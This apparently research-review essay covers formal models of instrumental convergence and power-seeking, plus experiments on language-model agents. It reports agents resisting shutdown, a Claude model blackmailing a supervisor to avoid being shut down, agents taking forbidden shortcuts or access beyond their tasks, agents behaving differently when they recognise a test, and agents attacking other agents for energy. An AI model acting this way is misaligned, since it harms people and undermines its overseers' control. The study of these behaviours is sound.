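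An agent with randomly chosen goals tends to favour having more choices later. Suppose there are five prizes, and the agent can either take one today, which ends the game, or wait and choose one of the other four tomorrow. It should take today's prize only if that prize is the best of the five. If the prizes' values are random, each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent waits four fifths of the time. With more prizes to choose from tomorrow, it waits more often.

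This bias can lead an agent to risk its survival, though it is easy to confuse with a wish to survive. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option that keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing opens up more possible choices, so an agent with random goals is more likely to play than to take the safe option.

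### Why resources are missing from the list

Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, because whether acquiring them leads to more choices or less uncertainty depends on the decision. If an agent's only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources delays the delivery. It is also unclear whether getting rid of people would give an agent more choices, since other people force many of the decisions an agent has to make.

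A commenter on an online draft of Gallow's paper doubted this result. The commenter expected that if an agent had a million steps ahead of it, most random goals would favour using an early step to improve its technology, so that everything it did afterwards had a larger effect. Gallow replied that this case involves two opposing biases. A first move that opens up more choices belongs to more plans, but those plans may be less predictable. Gallow didn't know which bias would be stronger.

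The commenter objected that Gallow's equal odds apply to complete plans, whereas convergence is a claim about first moves. Any single plan that begins with better technology is as likely to be preferred as any single plan that doesn't, but most of the best plans might still begin this way. The commenter added that neither bias applies if the agent can foresee every result and always has the same number of actions available.

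The commenter is right that first moves matter, but a small example suggests that the best first move depends heavily on the distribution we draw the goals from. Suppose an agent has three steps and a dial that starts at 0. It can use each step to turn the dial one notch up or down or leave it alone. Or it can spend the first step building a motor, which lets it turn the dial ten notches up or down, or leave it alone, at each of the other two steps. The dial can end in seven positions without the motor (−3 to 3) and in five with it (−20, −10, 0, 10 and 20).

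If the agent gives these twelve results independent random values, it builds the motor only five times in twelve. If it wants the dial as high or as low as possible, it always builds the motor. When the values are independent, being able to move the dial further is worthless unless it adds to the number of results. But under most goals we can name, similar outcomes have similar values. A laboratory that wants alloys tested will be almost as pleased with 70 as with 71. Gallow's failure to find a bias towards resources is therefore partly due to how the model draws goals.

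### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* is more favorable to the idea of convergence. It calls a probability distribution over final outcomes a *lottery* and describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries the agent could bring about from there. In this model, an agent has more power when it can bring about more lotteries.

Tarsney's random agent also maximises expected utility, but the conditions on its goals are looser than Gallow's. As in the work of Turner and colleagues, swapping values among outcomes doesn't change how likely a set of values is. Every range of values is possible, and the agent can't be indifferent between all outcomes. The values need not be independent of one another.

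Suppose the agent must choose between two positions, and some ranking puts one above the other. Tarsney defines three strengths of convergence:

- The ranking is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one.
- It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher position.
- It is *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses the higher position with probability 1.

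Each claim must hold for every way of drawing goals that meets the conditions. Tarsney then proves how strong the convergence is for several ways of ranking positions by power.

| Ranking | What the stronger position offers | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the weaker position offers, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | Lotteries that go beyond the weaker position's in every direction | Absolute |
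| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, once we swap the names of some outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, once we swap the names of some outcomes | Strict |

Inclusion is strictly convergent because extra lotteries can't leave the agent worse off, and for some goals one of them is the best available. The convergence isn't absolute, because the extra lotteries are useless for other goals. Under interiority, they help with any goal, because the agent can take its favourite lottery from the weaker position and improve it by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

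Swapping the names of outcomes allows comparisons between positions that lead to different outcomes, but it weakens the results. Suppose going up gives outcomes X, Y and Z with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, the first with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the second with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the names of X and Y turns the lottery from going up into the first lottery from going down, so going down counts as more powerful. But an agent that prefers X to Y will go up and an agent that prefers Y to X will go down, and these preferences are equally likely. The second lottery benefits only agents that would have gone down anyway.

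Permuted interiority does better because the stronger position goes beyond the renamed copy in every direction. As a result, some agents that would otherwise have slightly preferred the weaker position choose the stronger one. Others still choose the weaker position because they strongly prefer the outcomes it makes likely.

Survival is roughly a case of inclusion, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could get much the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information is also a case of inclusion, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

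### What an all-purpose resource would have to do

A resource such as money or computing power could satisfy interiority if it made the agent better at pursuing any end. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. With its present computing power, an agent can raise the probability of any one of them to 50%, leaving 25% for each of the others. With more computing power, it could reach 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. Every agent that isn't indifferent among the outcomes would want the extra computing power, and Tarsney points out that it would accept at least a small risk to get it.

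The table works out the largest acceptable risk for three agents, if failure means getting the worst outcome for certain.

| Values of the three outcomes | Expected utility now | Expected utility with more computing power | Largest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 16.7% |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.625 | 0.70 | 10.7% |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 6.3% |

An agent satisfied with only one outcome will risk more than twice as much as an agent satisfied with two. If the stronger position met only the inclusion condition, some agents would take a risk to reach it and others wouldn't.

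Tarsney admits that treating real resources this way involves "quite a bit of idealization". The condition is very demanding because it fails whenever the weaker position lets the agent rule out some outcome completely, since no amount of extra power can improve on a probability of zero. For example, if the alloy agent opens an unauthorised second account to get more hours, it can no longer ensure that it never opens one. An agent whose goals include staying within its permission may therefore turn down the extra hours, however useful they would be for the simulations. Most real acquisitions close off something in this way, even if only another use of the agent's time.

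### Positions that no measure of power can rank

Tarsney proves that if a measure of power can compare every pair of positions, it cannot predict what a random agent will choose, even in the weak sense.

The proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, and the other three then have a probability of 1/3 each. In the other position, it can raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

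An agent that is easy to please, with three outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, should eliminate the bad outcome, which gives it an expected value of 1, compared with 5/6 from raising the probability of a good one. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0, gets 1/3 by eliminating a bad outcome and 1/2 by raising the probability of the good one. Most random agents will therefore choose to eliminate an outcome if most are easy to please, and to raise a probability if most are hard to please. Tarsney's conditions allow both possibilities, so they can't determine which position is more powerful in a way that predicts agents' choices.

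Agents close to *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, are an exception. For any agent, even one that is easy to please, the expected utility of absolute power is at least as high as that of any other position, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. An agent with a good chance of getting either might therefore accept large risks, unless it already expects to do very well without such power. For an agent among many others of similar strength, seeking power usually brings risks and closes off other options, so convergence may be of little use in predicting what it will do.

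An agent can have even absolute power in this sense without disadvantaging anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together who are so deferential that each could have any topping just by asking, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other, but the theorems don't cover that case.

### What the models imply for standing obligations

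Neither philosopher applies these models to arrangements for keeping resources, such as the alloy agent's floor of 1,500 hours, so what follows is an inference from their results.

A binding rule can make the future more predictable, and it protects what the agent wants now from a later self with other desires. Gallow's biases favour the rule for both reasons, but it also removes later choices, which counts against it. Whether the advantages outweigh this drawback depends on what the agent expects its later self to do and which rules it can make.

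Suppose the January session can leave the October session free or bind it to keep the reserve. The January session may also be able to bind the October session to spend the reserve on a particular simulation. The four final outcomes are keeping or spending the reserve, each with or without a rule. If their values are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, we can calculate how often the January session makes a rule.

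| What an unbound October session would do | Makes a rule, if it can only require keeping the reserve | Makes a rule, if it can require either |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the January session prefers | 33% | 50% |
| Certainly spend the reserve | 50% | 67% |
| Keep or spend it, with equal probability | 50% | 70% |

If the October session wants the same things as the January session, making a rule has no systematic advantage, and being able to make only one rule is a disadvantage. If the October session will want something else, the January session is more likely to prefer making a rule. With only one possible rule, that probability rises only to 50%, because the decision is then between two acts with fixed probabilities. It rises above 50% if the January session can choose what the rule requires. These percentages assume random goals and aren't forecasts, but they show which features of the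 situation make an agent more likely to bind itself.

Tarsney's model assumes that the agent is certain its values won't change, so it omits the reason to bind a later self that might have different goals. Under this assumption, a binding rule only removes lotteries from the agent's options, and by the inclusion result a random agent is more likely to stay unbound than to adopt the rule.

Binding itself to a future choice can still help an agent with fixed desires if someone else is predicting what it will do. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent wants only paperclips. A reliable predictor has already given the agent 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would later hand one back, and nothing otherwise. The agent can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. If it learned the prediction, it would refuse to hand one back, because doing so would only lose it a paperclip.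 The predictor would have foreseen this and given it nothing. If the agent stays ignorant and treats its own choices as evidence about the prediction, it will hand one back. Such an agent therefore gives up the 90, hands one back and ends up with 9. An agent that could bind itself to hand one back would keep the 90 and end up with 99.

Suppliers also give better terms to customers who can't back out. But a contract for cheaper computing hours adds some possibilities and removes others, so the set of lotteries available with the contract usually doesn't contain the set available without it, or vice versa. In those cases, we can't use Tarsney's rankings to tell whether the alloy agent is likely to sign. An agent with nearly absolute power would have less use for such contracts, because it wouldn't need suppliers to trust it and a binding promise would rule out some outcomes. It might still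 accept temporary obligations while gaining that power.

### Whether goals are anything like random

Gallow and Tarsney both use random goals to represent ignorance of an agent's goals, and neither claims that training produces random goals. Gallow thinks it reasonable to expect a system trained for a task to want to do that task, but sets this aside for the sake of argument. Tarsney says that actual agents might predictably have values that make them uninterested in power.

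Thorstad takes Gallow's results as evidence that we can't get alarming conclusions from almost no assumptions. Anyone who predicts dangerous power-seeking has to say something about how a system learns and what it learns from. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that we need to know how much weight an agent gives to each of its goals, because something that helps with one goal may not serve them all taken together.

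More information could also strengthen the argument for convergence. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, note that Gallow's result assumes total ignorance of an AI's goals, and they suggest adding assumptions about its surroundings. If people constantly destroy AI systems to replace them with better ones, take the products of their work and frustrate most of their goals, a desire for power or self-preservation is more likely to end in catastrophe. This is plausible, but it makes the conclusion depend on how people treat AI systems, which is partly under our control.

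Tarsney rightly notes that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. But a 50% estimate that comes from not knowing an agent's goals is weak evidence about a particular system. Tarsney also thinks it would be more interesting to know how likely an agent is to seek power when it would probably fail and would lose a lot by failing. To calculate that, we would need to know where its goals come from.

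Choosing goals at random also leaves out how outcomes are related. The dial example showed this for Gallow's independent values, and Tarsney's condition about swapping has a similar effect. It makes "as many tested alloys as possible" no more likely than a goal with the same values scrambled among the same outcomes. Training on human tasks surely favours the orderly goal. More computing power helps with many orderly goals, so the bias towards resources might be stronger in a realistic model than in Gallow's. The aversion to taking resources without permission might also be stronger, if training rewards staying within limits.

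### Whether agents maximise and keep their goals

Like Bostrom, Tarsney doubts that the danger of exploitation will turn every capable agent into an expected-utility maximiser, but adopts the assumption because it is standard. Thorstad also notes that this model doesn't obviously describe artificial agents well.

An agent might also dislike seeking power, whatever it could do with that power. Tarsney accepts that no goal would then be absolutely convergent, since a strong enough aversion could outweigh any benefit. But if we know nothing about the agent, an attraction to power is as likely as an aversion, so the weaker forms of convergence might still hold. This defence depends on complete ignorance, whereas developers try to train agents to have the aversion and not the attraction. How well they succeed is an empirical question.

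Desires can change in Gallow's model, and agents tend to prevent such changes. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires agents to do so. They argue that it requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it *has*. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to one of its goals. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that this is a dispute about the word "goal". The reader argued that somebody who cares about avoiding murder as Gandhi did would refuse to become a murderer, whether or not we call that a requirement of rationality.

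The reader's objection seems right about agents that care now about what happens later. The agent in Gallow's tree judges a change in its desires by its present desires, and such an agent will often resist the change. Southan and colleagues could still be right that an agent can be perfectly good at choosing means without judging changes to its goals by its present ones. That agent would have no reason to constrain its later self merely because its desires will change.

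## Controlled experiments on language-model agents

Researchers can test whether trained systems behave as the theory predicts. Most recent experiments use language models, which generate text and, when connected to tools, can run commands, send emails and spend money. In a scenario test, researchers put a model in a situation where taking resources or avoiding replacement would serve its goal, and see what it does. In a long-running simulation, they give it an operation to run, such as a shop, and see whether it can keep itself supplied.

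Scenario tests mainly measure propensity, while simulations mainly measure capability, because the agent in a simulation already has instructions to make money and only has to succeed. Results of both are easy to misread. An agent that never takes a forbidden route may be unwilling to, or may not have found it. If an agent runs out of cash, it may see no point in a reserve, or it may forecast badly.

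An agent's propensity also depends on the pressure it is under. *PropensityBench* (2025) compares its method to a stress test, in which the agent faces constraints that could arise in ordinary work. The method differs from a jailbreak, in which someone keeps rewording a request until a model's safeguards fail.

### Shortcuts in office work

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven tasks that a remote assistant might do, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a budget shortfall is about to slow down a team's cloud service. The agent can scale the service back and request more money, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another task, the shortcut is to submit a computing job under someone else's account, which has a higher quota. The researchers scored what changed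 in the test environment, regardless of what the agent said.

They ran every task three times per model under each of eight conditions, for 210 runs per condition and 1,680 in total. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs (5.1%).

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| Same, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| Same, but the rule is vague | 14 | 6.7% |
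| Same, but success is critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Same, but success is critical and a matter of survival | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

Agents took the shortcut about nine times as often when the official route was blocked, while raising the stakes had no clear effect. This fits an instrumental explanation fairly well, since the agents took the shortcut most often when the task required it and almost never when it was useless. But even with the official route blocked, they did not take it in more than four fifths of the runs. The total includes 18 cases in which the agent had permission and so broke no rule.

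Two models faced the same blocked budget request. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, cut what it safely could but was still 500 credits short. It took the credits from another team and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer later. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reported its shortfall and left the task unfinished.

Ignorance of the rules probably explains few of the cases. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 runs and confirmed that the agent had used the shortcut to further its task in 83. In 74 of these it had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened the policy or another document that stated the limit. Opening a document doesn't prove that the agent understood it, though, and clearer instructions helped. In a small follow-up with blocked routes, two Google Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did an approved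 way to report that they were stuck.

The same two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none in 168 runs each. That result is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 2%, which would mean many violations over millions of tasks.

Most of these shortcuts meet an immediate need, but in one task a support agent can leave unapproved notes for its own future sessions instead of passing information to the next shift through an approved queue. This task and three others produced only 13 cases in 960 runs. That is mildly reassuring, but the approved queue usually met the need, so the agent had little reason to leave the notes.

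### Taking more than the task needs

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, tested whether agents gather resources or access beyond what their work requires. They had seven models each act as administrator of a Linux computer, with a queue of ten maintenance tasks to work through in one continuous conversation. Each model went through the queue ten times under each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks in all. Another language model judged whether the agent had gone beyond the task, for example by hoarding resources, widening its own access or hiding its actions.

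The judge flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with 40, or 1.4% of the total. Corrected rates for individual models ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average score for resource acquisition alone was below 1%. To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, the researchers explicitly told one model to gain privileges and resist termination, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs.

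Some of the flagged behaviour looks more like confusion than planning. Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of upcoming tasks and often started on them before anyone had assigned them, guessing from the names what they required. A manager would still want to prevent this, but it is poor evidence that the model was trying to gain power.

In two of the conditions, the agent was warned that it would be terminated if its pass rate fell below 70%. With the warning alone, the judge flagged 7 of 700 tasks, compared with 14 of 700 without any manipulation. These counts are too small to show that threats reduce power-seeking, but there is no sign that threats increase it. The warning did lead Claude Opus 4.6 to go back and repair earlier tasks when its pass rate was too low. It finished its current task first and openly gave termination as the reason for the repairs. An agent can evidently work to keep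 itself running without hiding anything or widening its access.

The judge flagged 8.7% of the tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and only 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Like the blocked-route result, this suggests that agents overstep more often when the permitted way isn't working. Azarm and colleagues also suspect that their tasks, which ended after 25 turns at most, were too short for accumulated control to become useful. If so, the low rates are weak evidence of how agents would behave in projects that last for months.

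### Threats of shutdown and replacement

In the most widely reported experiments, the agent itself faces shutdown. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would trigger their shutdown. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still went on to answer more problems. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

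These models had conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. Telling them to comply with shutdown cut the rate at which they resisted it to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instruction added that they should comply even if shutdown interrupted their task. It fell to 2% when the instruction to comply was given priority over all others.

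Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to carry out the shutdown, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers said they would wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system. If the models had been acting to preserve themselves, this should have increased their resistance. Conflicting instructions therefore seem to explain most of the resistance, although they explain Grok 4's behaviour less well.

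In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave its Claude 4 model access to fictional company emails, which showed that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This shows that a model can choose a seriously harmful way to keep operating without being told to, but a single scenario can't show which details of the scenario led to the threat.

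In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, tried to separate those features. They built 11 scenarios, some adapted from Anthropic's, varied 12 features independently, and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. The misconduct was usually mild. In one group of scenarios, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive could suppress a message that recommended discontinuing the assistant, cancelling an upgrade to it or stopping its wider use.

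Stating a goal for the agent and putting the agent's goal in conflict with people's goals had two of the largest effects. When either feature had a clear effect in a given model and scenario, that effect was an increase in misconduct in 92% of cases. Threats to the agent had less consistent effects. Plain instructions, including instructions to avoid actions that people would disapprove of, also had large effects. Features that should matter to a strategic agent explained about as much of the behaviour as features that shouldn't, such as the amount of irrelevant text. More capable models did not act more strategically by this measure, though they responded more strongly to conflicts over goals.

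In the institute's scenarios, it made little difference whether the forbidden act would achieve anything. This fits poorly with the instrumental explanation, because an agent that acts for the sake of results should care a lot about that. In the office tasks, by contrast, agents almost stopped taking a permitted shortcut when it was useless. The two findings may be compatible, because the office agents had a job to finish and could see whether the shortcut helped. In the institute's scenarios, the clues about usefulness were subtler than the long passages about threats and conflicts, and Järviniemi and colleagues don't know whether the models noticed them.

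In one scenario involving a real resource, a user asks an assistant to email colleagues and oppose an urgent purchase of GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Recent Claude models almost always sent the email when their goals matched the user's, but often asked for clarification first when the goals conflicted. The researchers counted this as misconduct because the decision couldn't wait. They found nothing obviously sinister in the models' reasoning, and the models may simply have asked out of politeness before acting on a contested decision.

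### How researchers find rare behaviour

The institute's first scenarios typically produced no misconduct, so the researchers changed them until some appeared. They believe this practice is common in the field, and it can produce misleading results. Suppose a researcher tries twenty wordings of a scenario that includes a threat and keeps the one that produces the most misconduct. That wording's high rate will be partly due to luck. If the researcher then removes the threat, the rate will probably fall, but it would probably have fallen after any other change too.

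Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing each revision on randomly chosen models and combinations of features. Their comparisons between features are therefore more trustworthy than those from a scenario tuned to one model under one threat. The absolute rates of misconduct are still inflated, because they kept only versions of the scenarios that produced misconduct.

### Role-play and recognising a test

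A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, which could bias results in either direction. It might follow the rules to pass the test, or break them because its actions appear to have no real consequences.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched the models' visible reasoning and replies and found clear signs that a model recognized it was being tested in only 11 of 1,680 runs. The true number may be higher, because the search could find only what models wrote down. In ten of the 11 runs, the agent didn't take the shortcut. One Gemini model reasoned that it would fail an alignment test if it violated the policy, which suggests that recognizing a test can make a model look safer than it is. In the UK institute's scenarios, the Claude 4.5 models remarked more often that they were being tested than the other models whose reasoning the researchers could read.

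Role-play is a separate explanation, because a model can act out a part without suspecting a test. Language models learn from human writing, including stories about computers that resist being shut down. A model told about a secret affair and a shutdown at 5 p.m. may continue the story with blackmail. The office tasks are less open to this objection because a budget shortfall doesn't resemble the plot of a thriller, which is a reason to give their low rates more weight than the blackmail result when estimating ordinary behaviour. The blackmail result still matters, since a model with access to a real email account could do real damage while acting out a villain's part.

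Imitation is especially hard to rule out when a test scores only what a model writes. InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written tasks published in 2025, covers six behaviours, including evading shutdown, self-copying and deceiving people. Another model scores each answer for signs of instrumental reasoning. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the tasks to follow one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. In the last stage, the model earned rewards for correct answers to maths, coding and other problems that a program could check.

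The score rose and then fell during that stage, whereas it should have risen throughout if training for results makes a model more inclined to seek power. The judge counted 19 of the 76 answers (25%) before the model had any training by reward or preference, 35 (46%) early in the final stage, and 9 (12%) at the end. A larger version of the model also scored lower at the end than at the start.

This is evidence against a simple link between reward training and power-seeking, but only for problems with checkable answers, where a model has little use for money or access. The measurements are also not very reliable, since a second judge scoring the same answers agreed with the first on 69% of them on average and on only 55% at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues note that a positive score shows that the reasoning appeared in an answer, not that the model has a corresponding goal.

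### Keeping a business supplied

Simulated businesses come closer to the alloy agent's problem, because the agent must have enough money to pay charges it knows are coming. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the takings. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

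Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models at that time, finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Its worst run ended at $476, with no sales. Runs usually failed because of a small mistake about time, such as assuming that a delivery had arrived in the morning when it was due later that day. The agent would then find nothing to stock and never recover. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, saw that the daily fee was still leaving its account, and reported this to the FBI as a financial crime.

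An agent trying to protect its money could have waited a few hours and restocked the machine. This agent's messages read more like an escalating complaint, so imitation of text explains them better than a plan to protect resources does.

Backlund and Petersson also varied the daily fee for a weaker model, GPT-4o mini. At $5 a day, the starting $500 would cover 100 days, and every run ended before then. Removing the fee didn't increase sales. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how a model can fail to provide for itself simply because it loses track of what is happening.

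Later simulations are harder. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a full year and includes dishonest suppliers. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models ¥100,000 each to run online shops for a simulated year, with five runs per model. Operating costs come out of the bank account every day, but revenue from a sale stays locked for nine days before the agent can withdraw it. No run had any revenue available before day 15, so an agent has to keep enough of its starting money to cover at least two weeks of operating costs.

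Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy. Two of these were GPT-5.5 runs that failed on day 17, before any revenue had arrived. Across all runs, bank accounts were overdrawn on 177 mornings. On 66 of those mornings, the agent had enough released revenue to cover the overdraft but hadn't withdrawn it.

Reserves protected the agents but seem to have limited their growth. Three models kept more than ¥15,000 in the bank throughout every run, and they finished sixth, tenth and eleventh. Among the models that never went bankrupt, the two that earned the most kept the smallest average balances. An agent with profitable uses for its money gives up growth by holding cash, so the size of its reserve alone doesn't show how well it plans for the future.

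The agents in this simulation could also leave instructions for their later selves by saving up to 20 notes. These notes remained when the software deleted old messages from long conversations, which the agents were told would happen. Only 2.1% of the agents' actions involved notes, and they repeated about a third of their catalogue and supplier searches. GPT-5.5 used the notes most and still went bankrupt twice, so keeping notes did not reliably prevent bankruptcy. Fan and colleagues report little evidence that agents used the notes to set lasting rules about money.

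Late planning does even more harm in some simulations. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) tested 11 models as the finance chief of a simulated lending company over 132 months. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) explains that new funding in this simulation arrives one to six months after the agent asks for it, and that the company fails as soon as its cash goes below zero. If the company is losing $1 million a month, the agent must ask while it still has at least $6 million to be sure the company survives until the funding arrives.

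The best current models sometimes plan for their future resources. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), another simulated company, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a program that estimated future cash from customer numbers and cancellations. Claude Fable 5 wrote one that tracked when payments would arrive and projected its final balance under several scenarios, including a very bad one. But most models struggled to avoid bankruptcy, and a simple fixed strategy ended with more cash than any of them.

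In *AutoVend* (2026), where agents restock a network of vending machines, a simple rule for ordering stock also did better than four of the five models. This gives some support to Bratman's argument that an agent with limited time to think should settle some questions in advance, because an agent that adopted the rule and kept to it would have done better than most of these models did by deciding afresh each time.

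The agents were instructed to run a business, so all of this planning was authorised. The simulations show what agents can do to secure future money and how often they fail, but not whether an agent would try to secure it against its principal's wishes.

### Competing for energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave models no task in most of their experiments. Their agents live on a grid, where moving uses 2 units of energy and staying still uses 1. Agents die when they run out of energy. They can collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy.

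In the harshest test, two agents start next to each other with 20 units of energy each and nothing to collect. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each comes from about six trials, so the differences between models are very uncertain.

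Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as evidence of a survival instinct learned from human writing. When they added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%, which they take to mean that the original attacks weren't mere game-playing. But a strong drive to survive shouldn't depend so much on one sentence. The prompt included the words "die" and "kill", so the model may just have been writing what usually comes next in a story about starvation. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked half the time with or without the added sentence, which doesn't fit either explanation especially well.

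This test involves taking a resource for immediate use. With no energy left to find, a successful attack gives the winner about 20 more turns and nothing to plan for. In a separate experiment with plenty of energy, some agents' behavior came a little closer to saving. Reproduction used 150 units, and most agents reproduced as soon as they had enough energy, but some waited until they had much more. The researchers describe the waiting as a conservative strategy. It could equally be a side effect of the plentiful energy, since an agent that is slow to use energy will build up a large balance in those conditions.

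In another experiment, agents had to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone that would kill them. GPT-4o obeyed in 33% of trials, compared with 100% when the path was safe, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 always obeyed. Refusing isn't necessarily a sign of a survival instinct, because an agent that expects to die before it reaches the treasure can't complete the task by walking into the poison. Staying alive may be the more sensible way to interpret the instruction.

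### Rules that bind later rounds

In shared-resource games, taking too much now reduces what everyone can take later. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced a well-known version called GovSim, in which agents fish in the same lake. Even a completely selfish agent has to leave some fish to breed so that it can keep fishing.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) adds lasting rules to this game. Five agents each need 7 units of fish per round for 12 rounds, and an agent that falls short must use its savings or leave the game for good. After each catch, the agents can propose a law written as a short program, which applies automatically in every later round if a majority approves it. Such a law is a standing obligation because the agents can use it to limit their own future catches.

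The agents often proposed laws. Eight models made 2,171 proposals in the main runs, and 531 became law. Nearly half of the proposals were catch limits, and about a third of those passed. When the lake could support everyone, 75% of the groups that could make laws finished without anyone starving, compared with 53% of those that couldn't. This is encouraging but weak evidence that making laws helps, because the difference could be due to chance once we allow for the number of comparisons.

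The laws didn't help when fish became scarce. In one version of the game, the lake shrinks, but the early surplus is just large enough to cover the later shortage if the agents save it. Only 5% of groups avoided starvation, with or without laws. The agents readily made lasting rules, but those rules didn't build up the reserve needed for the shortage.

In the harshest version, the lake eventually yields 28 units a round, but the group needs 35. Some groups started with a shared treasury of 100 units. Covering a shortage of 7 units in all 12 rounds would take only 84, so the treasury could save everyone if the agents passed a law to distribute it. The treasury raised the rate of survival without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%, but most groups still failed even though they had enough resources. Letting the agents reason longer had an equally large effect, which suggests that many groups failed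 because the agents weren't capable enough.

Groups without a treasury could also reduce demand by expelling a member. Rehm varied how one expulsion law appeared to the voters. They approved it 8% of the time when the preview named the member who would have to leave at once, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in a later round. Most voters in the second case mentioned the removal in their explanations, so they had noticed it. When AI systems review each other's arrangements, a reviewer may likewise approve a lasting rule because its harmful part hasn't taken effect yet.

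Framing mattered even more. In the harshest version, agents without extra guidance voted for their own removal 34% of the time. Adding one sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. The natural reading is that each sentence gave the models a different role to play. If they do have a fixed tendency to preserve themselves, it is weak enough for a single sentence to override.

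### Taking now and providing for later

The experiments differ in when the agent needs the resource, and in whether it has permission to secure it.

| Experiment | What the agent can secure | When it is needed | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Instrumental Choices* | Credits, quota, a running job | Mostly at once; later sessions in one task | Usually forbidden |
| *SysAdmin* | Access, tools and data beyond the task | Within ten short tasks | Outside the assignment |
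| Palisade's maths problems | Its own continued operation | For the remaining problems | Depends on the instructions |
| *Propensity Inference* | Its own deployment or upgrades, in some scenarios | Later, through one act now | Against people's wishes |
| Masumori and Ikegami | Another agent's energy | At once | No rule against it |
| *Vending-Bench*, *E-Commerce Bench* | Cash for recurring charges | Over weeks and months | Authorised |
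| Rehm | Fish, savings and binding rules | Over later rounds | Authorised |

None of these experiments gives an agent both a long horizon and a way to secure resources against its principal's wishes. The agents were following instructions when they planned over months, and most of those that overstepped did so to get something they needed immediately.

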